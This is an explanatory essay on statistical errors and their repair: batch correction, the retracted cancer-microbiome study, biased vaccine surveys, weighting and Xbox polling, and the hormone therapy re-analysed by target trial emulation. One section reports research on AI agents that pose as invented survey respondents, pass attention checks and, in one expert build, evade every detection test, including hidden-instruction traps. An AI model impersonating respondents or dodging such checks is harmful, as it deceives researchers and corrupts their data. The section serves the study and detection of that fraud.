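A batch correction that ignores the groups tends to remove real differences between them, as probably happened with the mice. Many programs therefore let the analyst supply the group labels, then estimate the group differences and batch effects together and subtract only the batch effects. Nygaard and colleagues show that this method can make groups appear to differ when they do not.

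In the two-laboratory example, laboratory A measured 95 patients and 5 controls, and laboratory B measured 5 patients and 95 controls. Suppose the disease has no effect on the measurement, the laboratories are identical, and both groups have a true average of 10. By chance, the 5 controls in laboratory A average 9 and the 5 patients in laboratory B average 11.

| | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
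| Laboratory A, as measured | 10 (95 people) | 9 (5 people) |
| Laboratory B, as measured | 11 (5 people) | 10 (95 people) |
| Laboratory A, corrected | 11 | 10 |
| Laboratory B, corrected | 11 | 10 |

Within each laboratory the patients are 1 unit above the controls, so the estimated group difference is 1. The two large groups both average 10, which is consistent with that estimate only if laboratory A's readings are 1 unit too low. The program therefore adds 1 to every sample from A, which increases the difference between patients and controls from 0.1 to 1.

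The estimate causes no problem as long as the analyst remembers where it came from. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 2, a regression that includes the laboratory gives the same difference of 1, with a standard error of 0.65 and a p-value of about 0.12. The problem arises when someone analyses the corrected file as if one laboratory had measured all 200 people. An ordinary test then gives a standard error of 0.28 and a p-value of 0.0004, because it ignores how heavily the difference depends on chance variation in ten samples. With this layout, about 39% of such tests would be significant at the 5% threshold when the disease has no effect. Adding more samples in the same proportions would not lower that figure.

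Nygaard and colleagues checked this by replacing the data in a worked example from ComBat's documentation with random numbers, which produced far too many small p-values. They also re-analysed a published comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which several of the 17 chips contained only one of the two drugs. With ComBat and the treatment labels, 2,011 genes appeared to respond differently to the two drugs. The number fell to 11 when they left the data uncorrected and included the chip in the statistical model instead. The original researchers had prepared the data differently and counted two readings of each sample separately, so 2,011 is not their published figure. Including the chip in the model avoids the false confidence, but the results are still less precise than they would have been with an even layout.

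*Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (Tonkin-Hill, 2023) demonstrates the problem with simulated bacteria. The simulation had 200 samples in four batches, and the only differences were between batches. Tonkin-Hill randomly assigned each sample one of two invented diseases and corrected the data with a method called SNM, which uses the disease labels. The batch differences disappeared and the invented diseases stayed mixed together, as they should. Tonkin-Hill then made the diseases depend on the batch. In the code, two batches contain only the first disease, and in the other two the second is about five times as common as the first. This time, the correction separated the samples into two groups according to their invented disease.

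### A cancer test that worked on zeros

In 2020 Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on diagnosing cancer from microbial DNA. They searched 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of sequences from patients' tumours, healthy tissue and blood. In 32 of 33 cancer types they found a distinctive mixture of microbes. Most of their machine-learning models were 95 to 100% accurate, and some worked from blood alone. The findings were central to the founding of the company Micronoma.

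Oddly, some of the species the models relied on were known only from the sea, plants or extreme environments. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, traced the results to two separate errors.

The first problem was that most of the reads identified as bacterial were human. Poore's team had started with the reads that did not match a reference copy of the human genome, but this imperfect filter left between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads in the average sample. The team then compared the reads with a database of nearly 60,000 microbial genomes. Many were unfinished drafts containing human DNA mislabelled as bacterial, and the database did not include the human genome, which would have matched the human reads better.

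The 2020 paper reported an average of 560,000 reads per bladder cancer sample from *Streptococcus*, a common genus of bacteria, whereas Gihawi and colleagues found 36. They reproduced the error step by step for one tumour. A database of *Streptococcus* genomes alone produced 1.4 million matches, 98% of which were human DNA. Adding the human genome to the database reduced the *Streptococcus* matches to about 11,000.

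Inflated counts alone would not explain such accurate models, since human DNA contaminates every kind of tumour. The second error came when Poore's team normalised the counts to remove batch effects. *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus, had no reads in 17,624 of the 17,625 samples. Yet after normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples in the collection had a value that low. A model could use these values to identify the cancer almost perfectly, and the virus became its most important feature. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of error data leakage.

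Gihawi and colleagues tested how much accuracy could come from such marks alone. They selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data could not distinguish one cancer type from another. They then replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values and ran the original team's code on 12,803 tumours. The typical model recognised 94% of the tumours of its own cancer type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the models were at least as accurate as the published ones. This is strong evidence against the published accuracy figures because it does not depend on which bacteria really live in tumours.

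### What re-analysis could fix

Both errors were in the analysis, so anyone could correct them by comparing the stored reads with a better database and leaving out the faulty normalisation. The need to normalise, however, came from the study design. Many hospitals had supplied the tumours and several centres had sequenced them, and a hospital or centre often handled some cancers much more than others. This does little harm in a search for human mutations, which was the Atlas's purpose, but it matters a great deal in a search for traces of bacteria, because each hospital and laboratory can add its own contaminants.

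It is still unclear exactly how the normalisation went wrong. Gihawi and colleagues could compare the numbers before and after but could not identify the faulty step. Tonkin-Hill's simulation does not exactly reproduce what happened either. Tonkin-Hill added a note, after Gregory Sepich-Poore, the 2020 paper's first author, pointed it out, explaining that the original normalisation had used the type of sample, such as tumour or blood, and not the type of cancer. But normalisation can add information about cancer type without using the cancer labels. If it shifts each centre's samples by a different amount, samples that all began at zero end up with values that identify the centre. If most of a centre's samples are of one cancer, those values identify the cancer too.

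Tonkin-Hill also tried to remove the effects of hospital and body site from the real data, using healthy tissue from the cancer patients as a control. The analysis began with 1,809 tumours of 16 types. After the corrections, a model identified the cancer type correctly 6% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common type. As with the mice, the correction may have removed a real signal along with the false one. It would remove from the data a bacterium that lives in both a tumour and the healthy tissue beside it, as well as much of the difference between two cancers from different hospitals. Tonkin-Hill accepts that the result does not rule out a link between microbes and cancer.

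The original team defended its conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, Mcdonald and colleagues, 2024). Within individual batches, models predicted cancer types equally well from raw and normalised data. Only about 1% of the genomes in the original databases contained human DNA, and the team still found differences between cancers when it repeated its analyses with cleaner databases and with Gihawi's methods. The 1% figure is not very reassuring, because a huge number of human reads can match just a few contaminated genomes. The comparison within batches is a better argument, because a fault in the normalisation cannot affect raw data. But samples sequenced at the same centre could still come from different hospitals and parts of the body, so a model could tell them apart without detecting anything about cancer.

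*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024. According to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, other researchers had cited it 610 times by then. The notice said that expert reviewers had considered both the criticisms and the reply, and that the affected conclusions were "no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction, which came four months after their defence appeared. More than a dozen other studies had used the same data, and Gihawi and colleagues think the results of those studies are probably invalid too.

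In September 2025 the Johns Hopkins University members of Gihawi's team published a larger study of 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types. As ecancer reports, they removed human reads more thoroughly and used control samples to identify likely contaminants. For half of the microbial reads, the retracted paper's count was 56 times as high as theirs. They found microbes with well-known links to cancer, including the papillomavirus that causes cervical cancer and a bacterium associated with stomach cancer, so the stricter filtering had not removed everything. For many other cancers they found no association with microbes.

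This study also used the Atlas's stored sequences, so it corrected the counts without changing which hospitals had supplied which tumours. Tonkin-Hill argues that a reliable answer will require samples from the same parts of the body in people without cancer, and that a diagnostic test will require large trials of both patients and healthy people.

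## Covid vaccine surveys: 250,000 answers a week and a wrong estimate

Nobody has an independent count of the microbes in the Atlas's tumours, so nobody can check the corrected figures. Survey estimates of Covid vaccination in the United States are easier to check. In early 2021 several surveys asked adults whether they had received a first dose, while state and local offices reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) the doses they had given.

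*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's count. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest with Facebook, the US Census Bureau ran the Household Pulse, and the news site Axios ran the smallest with the polling company Ipsos. The response rates below come from the paper's 2021 preprint.

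| Survey | Answers | Invitation | Response rate | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook news feed | 1% | 17 points |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Text message and email | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | Standing panel, recruited by post | 50% | 4.2 points |

By the usual formula, 250,000 answers give a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.2 points, so Delphi-Facebook's error was dozens of times its apparent margin. The Household Pulse's intervals also missed the CDC's figure in almost every wave, while those of Axios-Ipsos contained it in 10 of 11 waves. The CDC's count is imperfect because states report late. If the count was off by 5%, Delphi-Facebook's error was between 14 and 20 points and Axios-Ipsos's between 1 and 7, so the surveys' ranking by error stays the same.

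Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC's figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 percentage points, and 29 surveys were off by more than chance would explain.

### Meng's identity

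The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that three quantities determine how far a sample's average is from the population's:

error = correlation between responding and the answer × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of the answer

Here f is the share of the population in the sample. To derive the formula, give every adult two numbers. R is 1 for people who respond and 0 for everyone else, and Y is 1 for people who have had a first dose and 0 for everyone else. The average of R over the whole population is f. The average answer in the sample is the sum of R × Y divided by the sum of R, or equivalently the population average of R × Y divided by f. Subtracting the population average of Y gives

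error = (average of R × Y − f × average of Y) / f

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and Y, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R is always 0 or 1. Writing σ for the standard deviation of Y,

error = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This is pure algebra, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as people answer truthfully.

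Suppose 250,000 of 255 million adults respond, half of all adults have had a first dose, and the correlation between responding and being vaccinated is 0.005. Then f is about 0.00098, √((1 − f)/f) is about 31.9, and σ is 0.5:

error = 0.005 × 31.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.08

The survey therefore finds 58% vaccinated when the truth is 50%, an error of 0.08. A random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which equals 0.08 when n is about 39, so the survey's effective sample size is about 39.

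In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that 114 out of every 100,000 vaccinated adults respond, compared with 82 out of every 100,000 unvaccinated ones. Vaccinated people are nearly 40% more likely to respond, and the correlation is tiny only because so few people in either group respond. A correlation of this size is realistic, since Meng estimated one of about −0.005 between responding to a large 2016 election survey and supporting Donald Trump.

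If Facebook had shown the survey to twice as many people and both groups had responded at the same rates as before, the error would still have been 8 points. The term √((1 − f)/f) falls as f rises, so a bigger sample would have reduced the error if the correlation had stayed at 0.005. But the correlation would have risen to about 0.007, cancelling the reduction.

Using the CDC's count as the truth, Bradley and colleagues put Delphi-Facebook's effective sample size below 10 in April 2021. This figure expresses the survey's error as a sample size, and it applies only to the question about vaccination. No one could have calculated it from the survey alone, because the data include only people who responded and so contain no information about how responding relates to vaccination. Meng points out that if the data did contain this information, one could calculate the error and subtract it.

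The Delphi-Facebook team had advised readers to use the survey to compare places, periods and groups, and to treat its single estimates with caution. This would have been good advice if the bias had been constant. But suppose vaccinated people are always 1.38 times as likely to respond as unvaccinated people, as in the example. The survey then overestimates by less than 2 points when 5% of adults have had a dose and by 8 points when 50% have, so it exaggerates the speed of vaccination. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys did this. Comparisons between states were poor in March, when Delphi-Facebook's ranking of the states had a correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's, but the correlation had risen to 0.78 by May.

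### How weighting works

All three teams weighted their data before publishing. To weight by education, for example, researchers look up each educational group's share of the adult population and divide it by the group's share of the respondents. The result is the weight of each respondent in that group. They then take a weighted average of the answers. The Household Pulse figures for late March 2021 show how this works:

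| Education | Share of respondents | Share of adults | Weight | Vaccinated, by the survey's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 14% | 39% | 2.8 | 39% |
| Some college | 32% | 30% | 0.9 | 44% |
| Four-year degree | 29% | 19% | 0.7 | 54% |
| Postgraduate degree | 26% | 11% | 0.4 | 67% |

These figures give an average of about 52% without weights and 47% with them. Weighting moves the estimate in the right direction, but the CDC's count a few days earlier was only about 35%. The Census Bureau's actual weights also adjusted for age, sex, state, race and household size, and the survey still overestimated vaccination by 14 points in May.

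Delphi-Facebook weighted for age, gender, state and some other attributes that Facebook held, but not for education or race. Even after weighting, only 21% of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults. In late March its estimate was 11 points too high. If the vaccination rates in the table are right, correcting the educational mix would have lowered the estimate by about 3 points, and correcting the racial mix by about another half a point.

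Most of the error must therefore lie within the groups. Suppose half of women in their forties without a degree trust public institutions. Among those who do, 60% are vaccinated and 6% respond to the survey. Among the others, 20% are vaccinated and 2% respond. The true vaccination rate is 40%, but three-quarters of the respondents come from the trusting half, so the survey's estimate is 50%. Weighting by age, sex and education doesn't change that estimate, because all these women get the same weight. Self-selection of this kind can also affect who joins a randomised experiment. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited software developers for one, some did not join because they would not work without AI.

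Weighting for trust would solve the problem, but researchers would have to ask about it in the survey and know how common it is among all adults. Political party might have served as a rough substitute. Axios-Ipsos weighted for party in 6 of its 11 waves, but the Census Bureau is not allowed to ask about political preferences. Neither of the large surveys weighted for whether people lived in the city or the country.

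Bradley and colleagues also tested how much the choice of weights mattered by reweighting one Axios-Ipsos wave with only the age and gender variables that Delphi-Facebook used. The resulting estimate was 37%, according to the preprint, compared with 46% for Delphi-Facebook and 35.2% for the CDC. So the cruder weights explain little of the gap between the two surveys. The most likely explanation for the rest is who responded. Ipsos recruited its panel from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had no internet at home. Leaving out 21 of these members raised the estimate by half a percentage point. The surveys also differed in wording, which could have affected the result. Axios-Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine and included "Yes, I have received the vaccine" among the possible answers.

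Weighting also makes an estimate less precise, because a few people with large weights can dominate the average. The Household Pulse's uneven weights made its 75,000 answers about as precise as 16,000 equally weighted ones, before accounting for bias.

Another pollster, AP-NORC, has weighted its Covid surveys to match the CDC's vaccination count since June 2021. This removes the error in the vaccination estimate, but only because that figure now comes from the CDC. The weighting may still improve estimates of related things that have no official count, such as attitudes to vaccines.

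### Polling Xbox players

Reweighting worked much better for a 2012 election poll, even though its sample looked much less representative. For 45 days before the US presidential election, players on Microsoft's Xbox console could answer a daily poll about how they would vote. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2013) analysed more than 700,000 responses from about 345,000 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The unadjusted answers pointed to a clear victory for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won. The adjusted estimates were in line with those of leading analysts who had combined hundreds of conventional polls.

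The Xbox poll had the advantage of recording the right information about its respondents: sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 vote. Size alone does not explain its success, since the magazine *Literary Digest* received over two million replies to its 1936 election poll and predicted the wrong winner.

Combining all these variables divides the electorate into 176,256 groups, far too many for ordinary weights. A survey might contain no Hispanic women over 65 in Ohio who call themselves moderate Republicans and voted for Obama, so there would be no answers to weight. Wang and colleagues therefore used a multilevel regression, which estimates support for Obama in each group partly from the answers of similar groups. Then, in a step called poststratification, they multiplied each estimate by the group's share of the electorate, taken from the 2008 exit polls, and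 added up the results.

The method assumes that Xbox players vote like other people in the same group. That would be doubtful if the groups were based only on age, sex and education, but they are also based on 2008 vote, and most people vote for the same party from one election to the next. Suppose half the electorate voted for Obama in 2008 and 90% of them plan to do so again. If the figure among the Xbox players in this half is 88%, this 2-point error shifts the national estimate by only 1 point. The 2008 vote helps for the same reason as the entrance marks at Ashby, since it measures nearly the same thing as the outcome at an earlier date.

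A later analysis supports this explanation. Many polls had shown a large swing to Romney after the first presidential debate. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, found that the mix of people responding had changed more than how people planned to vote, because Democrats became less willing to answer polls when their candidate was doing badly. Adjusting for demographics alone did not remove the false swing, but also adjusting for party, ideology and past vote removed most of it.

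The Xbox team published its analysis after the election, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been. More importantly, few survey questions have a predictor as good as past vote, with known totals for the whole population, and the vaccine surveys had nothing comparable. No adjustment could make the Xbox sample useful for estimating how many Americans own an Xbox, because everyone in the sample used one.

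### Answers written by AI

Every correction so far assumes that a person gave the answers. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that invents a person, remembers its earlier answers and stays in character. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless respondents. Weighting could make such answers more harmful, because an agent that claimed to have left education after high school would have received a weight of 2.8 in the example above, the same as a real member of that group.

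In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account on a commercial survey platform, which can check identities and track behaviour over time. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One co-author works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and Rothschild, who also worked on the Xbox polls, used to advise the company.

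Measurements of how often AI agents take real surveys vary widely. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Many real people failed some of the tests, so the researchers kept only the five that worked best, which included an analysis of typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Every commercial agent working from simple instructions failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the in-person respondents. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% at Prolific, not clearly different from the in-person rate, to 41% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

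Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific found less contamination. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. The flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because they were poor, while the chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, so its figures may not apply to surveys that accept anyone.

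Researchers can remove some of these answers after collection. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and about 0.86 among people tested in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But only about 59 MTurk respondents were left, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

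Researchers can clean data this way only if they plan for it. An old file of multiple-choice answers doesn't show how the respondents typed or whether they would have obeyed a hidden instruction. Even good tests can fail if the agent's designer knows about them. One expert with full knowledge of Zhang's tests built an agent that passed them every time, but it cost $6.23 per survey and participants were paid $1. That loss offers some protection for now, but it depends on the price of running AI.

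Real people who consult a chatbot are harder to deal with. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove that they used AI, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss people who use it only for help. Deleting such respondents removes real people the survey was supposed to represent, but keeping them may mean counting a chatbot's opinions as theirs.

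## Hormone therapy and heart disease: a flaw that re-analysis partly repaired

Nobody could correct the vaccine surveys using their own data, which included too little about how respondents differed from everyone else. The Nurses' Health Study began in 1976 with 121,700 American nurses, who reported every two years on their health, their habits and whether they took hormones after menopause. Researchers first used these reports to make a misleading comparison, but unlike the vaccine surveys, the reports contained most of the information needed for a better one.

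### Less heart disease, then more

Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy*, followed 70,533 of the nurses after menopause and counted 1,258 heart attacks and coronary deaths by 1996. Nurses who were taking hormones had 0.61 times the risk of those who had never taken them (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71). Other observational studies had similar results. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that combined several of them and found relative risks of 0.70 (0.65 to 0.75) for oestrogen alone and 0.66 (0.53 to 0.84) for oestrogen with progestin, a second hormone that protects the lining of the womb.

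In 2002 the researchers running the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial, reported the opposite. They had assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. The hazard ratio for heart disease in the hormone group was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63). Hodis's *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008* gives later estimates from the same trial of 1.22 to 1.23, with intervals that include 1. The evidence of harm over the whole trial is therefore borderline, but the results rule out a reduction of a third.

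Confounding was an obvious possible explanation, because the nurses who took hormones were leaner and smoked less. Their relative risk of heart disease was 0.54 after adjusting for age alone. Adjusting for weight, smoking and other risk factors raised it only to 0.61, and adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise gave 0.64. Perhaps nobody had recorded the differences that mattered.

Yet the same study nearly matched the trial's result for stroke. Grodstein and colleagues found a relative risk of 1.45 (1.10 to 1.92) for nurses on oestrogen with progestin, and the trial found 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85). If hormone users were healthier in some unrecorded way, hormones should have looked too safe for stroke as well. This is a reason to look for another flaw, though it doesn't rule out confounding, since stroke and heart disease have partly different causes.

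### Heart attacks in the wrong column

Grodstein and colleagues classified each nurse by what she had reported at the start of each two-year period. A nurse who first took hormones a month after returning her 1980 questionnaire still counted as a never-user until 1982. If she had a heart attack in 1981, the study counted it as a never-user's and ended her follow-up. Nurses who had already been taking hormones for years in 1976 entered the study as current users, and any woman who had already had a heart attack soon after starting hormones was excluded.

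This matters if hormones are most dangerous at the beginning. Suppose 10,000 women start hormones and 10,000 similar women do not. The hormones prevent no heart attacks, but they bring 50 forward from years 3 to 6 into the first two years.

| Heart attacks | Non-users | Hormone users |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–2 | 100 | 150 |
| Years 3–6 | 200 | 150 |
| All six years | 300 | 300 |

Counting from the first pill shows 50% more heart attacks among users in the first two years and no difference over all six. An analysis that starts in year 3 compares 150 heart attacks among the 9,850 remaining users with 200 among the 9,900 remaining non-users, which makes hormones appear to cut the risk by 25%. This comparison would be wrong even if the women had been randomly assigned to start hormones or not, because those most vulnerable to the hormones have already left the group.

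In the published figures, the apparent protection was strongest in nurses who had taken hormones for less than a year, with a relative risk of 0.40, and weakest after ten years or more, at 0.74. This pattern would be odd if hormones protected the arteries over time, but expected if early heart attacks had not been counted among users. However, the first group had only nine heart attacks, and Grodstein and colleagues acknowledged that they could say little about the first months of use.

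### Writing down the trial first

Target trial emulation is a way to avoid such comparisons. Researchers write the protocol for the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then use existing records to imitate it as closely as they can. Pearce (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, traces the idea to Dorn, who recommended in 1953 that researchers ask how they would conduct the study as an experiment.

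*Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) lists seven parts of the trial protocol: who is eligible, which treatments to compare, how to assign them, when follow-up starts and ends, what counts as an outcome, which effect to estimate, and how to analyse the data. In a real trial, eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up nearly always coincide. In stored records, they can happen at different times without anyone noticing. Comparing current users with never-users cannot emulate a trial, because no trial could assign a woman to have been taking hormones for the past five years.

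| | Original comparison | Emulated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared | Current users and never-users | Women who start hormones and eligible women who don't |
| Counting starts | At the first questionnaire that records hormone use | When a woman starts hormones |
| A woman who later stops | Moves to the past users | Stays with the women who started |

The last row describes an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every woman in the group where she began. If a woman stops taking hormones because of chest pain and later has a heart attack, the heart attack is still counted in the hormone group.

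Since the nurses returned a questionnaire every two years, researchers can begin a new imaginary trial at each one. A nurse who doesn't start hormones in the first trial may be eligible for the next. Because the same nurse can appear in several trials, researchers have to allow for this when they calculate confidence intervals. To imitate random assignment, they must still adjust for every important difference between the women who start hormones and those who don't.

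### What the nurses' records showed the second time

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, including Grodstein and Manson, applied this approach to the nurses in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008). They copied the design of the Women's Health Initiative and compared nurses who started taking oestrogen plus progestin with nurses who did not. Many women later stopped or started treatment, so the researchers also estimated what would have happened if every woman had kept to her initial choice. To do this, they used weights, as survey researchers do. A woman who had a one-in-three chance of continuing, and did continue, counted three times.

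| Hazard ratio for heart disease | Intention to treat (95% interval) | If all had kept to their initial choice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) | 1.61 (0.97–2.66) |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) | 0.98 (0.66–1.49) |
| Started within ten years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) | 0.54 (0.19–1.51) |
| Started later | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) | 1.20 (0.78–1.84) |

The re-analysis no longer showed a 39% reduction in risk. As in the invented example, there were more heart attacks early on and no clear difference overall. But every interval in the table includes 1, so the re-analysis is better evidence against the original finding than for early harm.

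The overall estimate also differs from the trial's 1.29. Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the length of follow-up and the time since menopause. According to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review, most women in the trial began hormones long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already higher. If hormones are harmless or helpful soon after menopause and harmful later, the average effect depends on how many of the women studied started early, so two sound studies can produce different estimates. The re-analysis gives this "timing hypothesis" some support. The difference between early and late starters had a p-value of 0.08 by intention to treat and 0.01 in the other analysis.

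According to the blogger lian939's *Article summary V follow up*, Meir Stampfer, another of Grodstein's co-authors in 2000, objected that an intention-to-treat analysis discards the main strength of the nurses' data, the repeated record of what each woman was actually taking. If many women switch, the two groups become alike and the estimate of any real benefit shrinks towards zero. The right-hand column partly addresses this objection. Its overall estimate is also close to 1, although its interval is wide enough to include a reduction of a third.

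A more serious reservation is that Hernán and colleagues, like the Xbox pollsters, published their answer after the right one was known. The trial's results had been published six years earlier.

In the re-analysis, Hernán and colleagues changed the study's design, not just the statistical test. They changed who entered the study, which groups they compared and when they began to count heart attacks. They could do this because the nurses had reported their hormone use and risk factors every two years, and the study had recorded when heart attacks occurred. If the study had asked the nurses about hormones only once, nobody could have reassigned those early heart attacks to the correct group.

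### Rubin's case for working blind

Rubin advises researchers to make all such decisions before they see any outcomes. They should first describe the hypothetical experiment, check that the dataset is large enough, and remove the outcomes from it. Next they should find out who chose each person's treatment and what that decision-maker knew. If the dataset records those facts well, they can look for groups in which treated and untreated people resemble each other. They should restore the outcomes only after that. This order guards against p-hacking, including the unintentional kind.

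Rubin's example is a US government study of breast cancer surgery. In six randomised trials, five-year survival after removing only the tumour was within 1.5 percentage points of survival after removing the whole breast. The General Accounting Office wondered whether this also held in ordinary hospitals, but a new trial would have taken about a decade. Its researchers asked doctors how they and their patients chose an operation, and listed about 20 factors, including tumour size, age and region. A cancer registry had recorded all of them for about 5,000 suitable patients.

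The researchers used these factors to estimate each woman's propensity score, the probability that she would have one operation rather than the other. They divided the women into five groups by score and checked whether, within each group, those who had different operations were otherwise alike. Where they were not, the researchers revised the scores, still without looking at who had survived.

If the important factors are missing or badly measured, Rubin usually advises researchers to find other data. He writes that "no amount of fancy analysis can salvage an inadequate data base" unless substantial scientific knowledge supports "heroic assumptions". Because he allows that exception, he is making the weaker claim about rescue. He also allows researchers to use a small dataset if it is the only one available for an important question, as long as someone starts work on a better one.

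Hernán and colleagues could not design their analysis blind to the outcomes, as Rubin recommends, because results from the same nurses were already public. But they had a published trial protocol to copy, which left them less freedom to choose a convenient comparison.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Hernán and Robins accept that researchers generally cannot tell whether an unrecorded confounder has biased an emulation, but they suggest ways to look for warning signs. Researchers can check an outcome that hormones should not affect, such as pneumonia. If hormone users also get less pneumonia, they were probably healthier to begin with. Researchers can also emulate a trial of stopping hormones. If both starting and stopping appear to prevent heart attacks, at least one of the comparisons is unfair.

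In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce their result by itself. Suppose some unrecorded risk factor is *a* times as common among never-users as among hormone users, and multiplies the risk of heart disease by *b*. If hormones do nothing, the largest relative risk this factor can create between the two groups is

ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the answer when *a* and *b* are equal. Setting both to E and the result to the observed relative risk R gives E² / (2E − 1) = R, and therefore

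E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

For a relative risk below 1, one first turns it upside down. The nurses' 0.61 becomes 1/0.61, or about 1.64, so

E = 1.64 + √(1.64 × 0.64) ≈ 2.66

A hidden risk factor could explain the whole result if it were 2.66 times as common among never-users and multiplied the risk of heart disease by 2.66. The E-value for the end of the interval nearest to 1 (0.71) is about 2.17.

These minimum strengths are enough only in the extreme case where every never-user has the risk factor. If half the never-users and 19% of the hormone users had it, and it multiplied the risk by 2.66, the relative risk would be about 0.72 even if hormones had no effect. Explaining 0.61 would take a stronger factor.

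The calculation uses only the published estimate, so it cannot show whether such a factor exists. It also deals only with confounding. Counting early heart attacks in the wrong group can create an apparent benefit without any hidden cause, and the E-value cannot detect that error. An E-value of 2.66 might still have seemed reassuring in 2000, because the researchers had already adjusted for smoking, weight, blood pressure and diabetes.

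### Thirty-two trials imitated with insurance records

One successful emulation, done after the trial, is weak evidence that the method works in general. The RCT-DUPLICATE project, which published its main results in *JAMA* in 2023, tested the method on 32 drug trials. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* describes how the team chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose main features it could find in insurance claims from two commercial databases and Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people.

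The correlation between the emulations' results and the trials' was 0.82. This is high, but correlation measures only whether the results rise and fall together, and it would be perfect even if every emulation exaggerated the benefit by the same factor. Agreement was better where the team could copy the trial closely, although the team made this comparison only after the main analysis.

In a follow-up analysis of 29 of the trials, three features accounted for much of the disagreement. Some treatments started in hospital, where insurance claims don't show individual drugs. Some trials made patients stop an existing drug when they joined, which rarely happens in ordinary care, so the trial measured the effect of stopping one drug as well as starting another. The emulations of these trials may have correctly estimated a slightly different effect. And some drugs took a long time to work, so routine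 records were likely to miss part of their effect.

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond this project and collects 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies.

| | Pairs | Correlation | Pairs that differed by no more than chance would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| Closer copies of the trial | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |
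| The rest | 44 | – | 68% |

If each emulation estimated the same effect as its trial, about 95% of pairs should pass the test in the last column. Even the closer copies passed less often than that, and imprecise studies pass more easily than precise ones. On average, the emulations made the treatments look neither better nor worse than the trials did. For major heart and circulatory events, however, their relative risks were about 9% lower than the trials' (2 to 15%). The original nurses' study erred in the same direction, but by much more.

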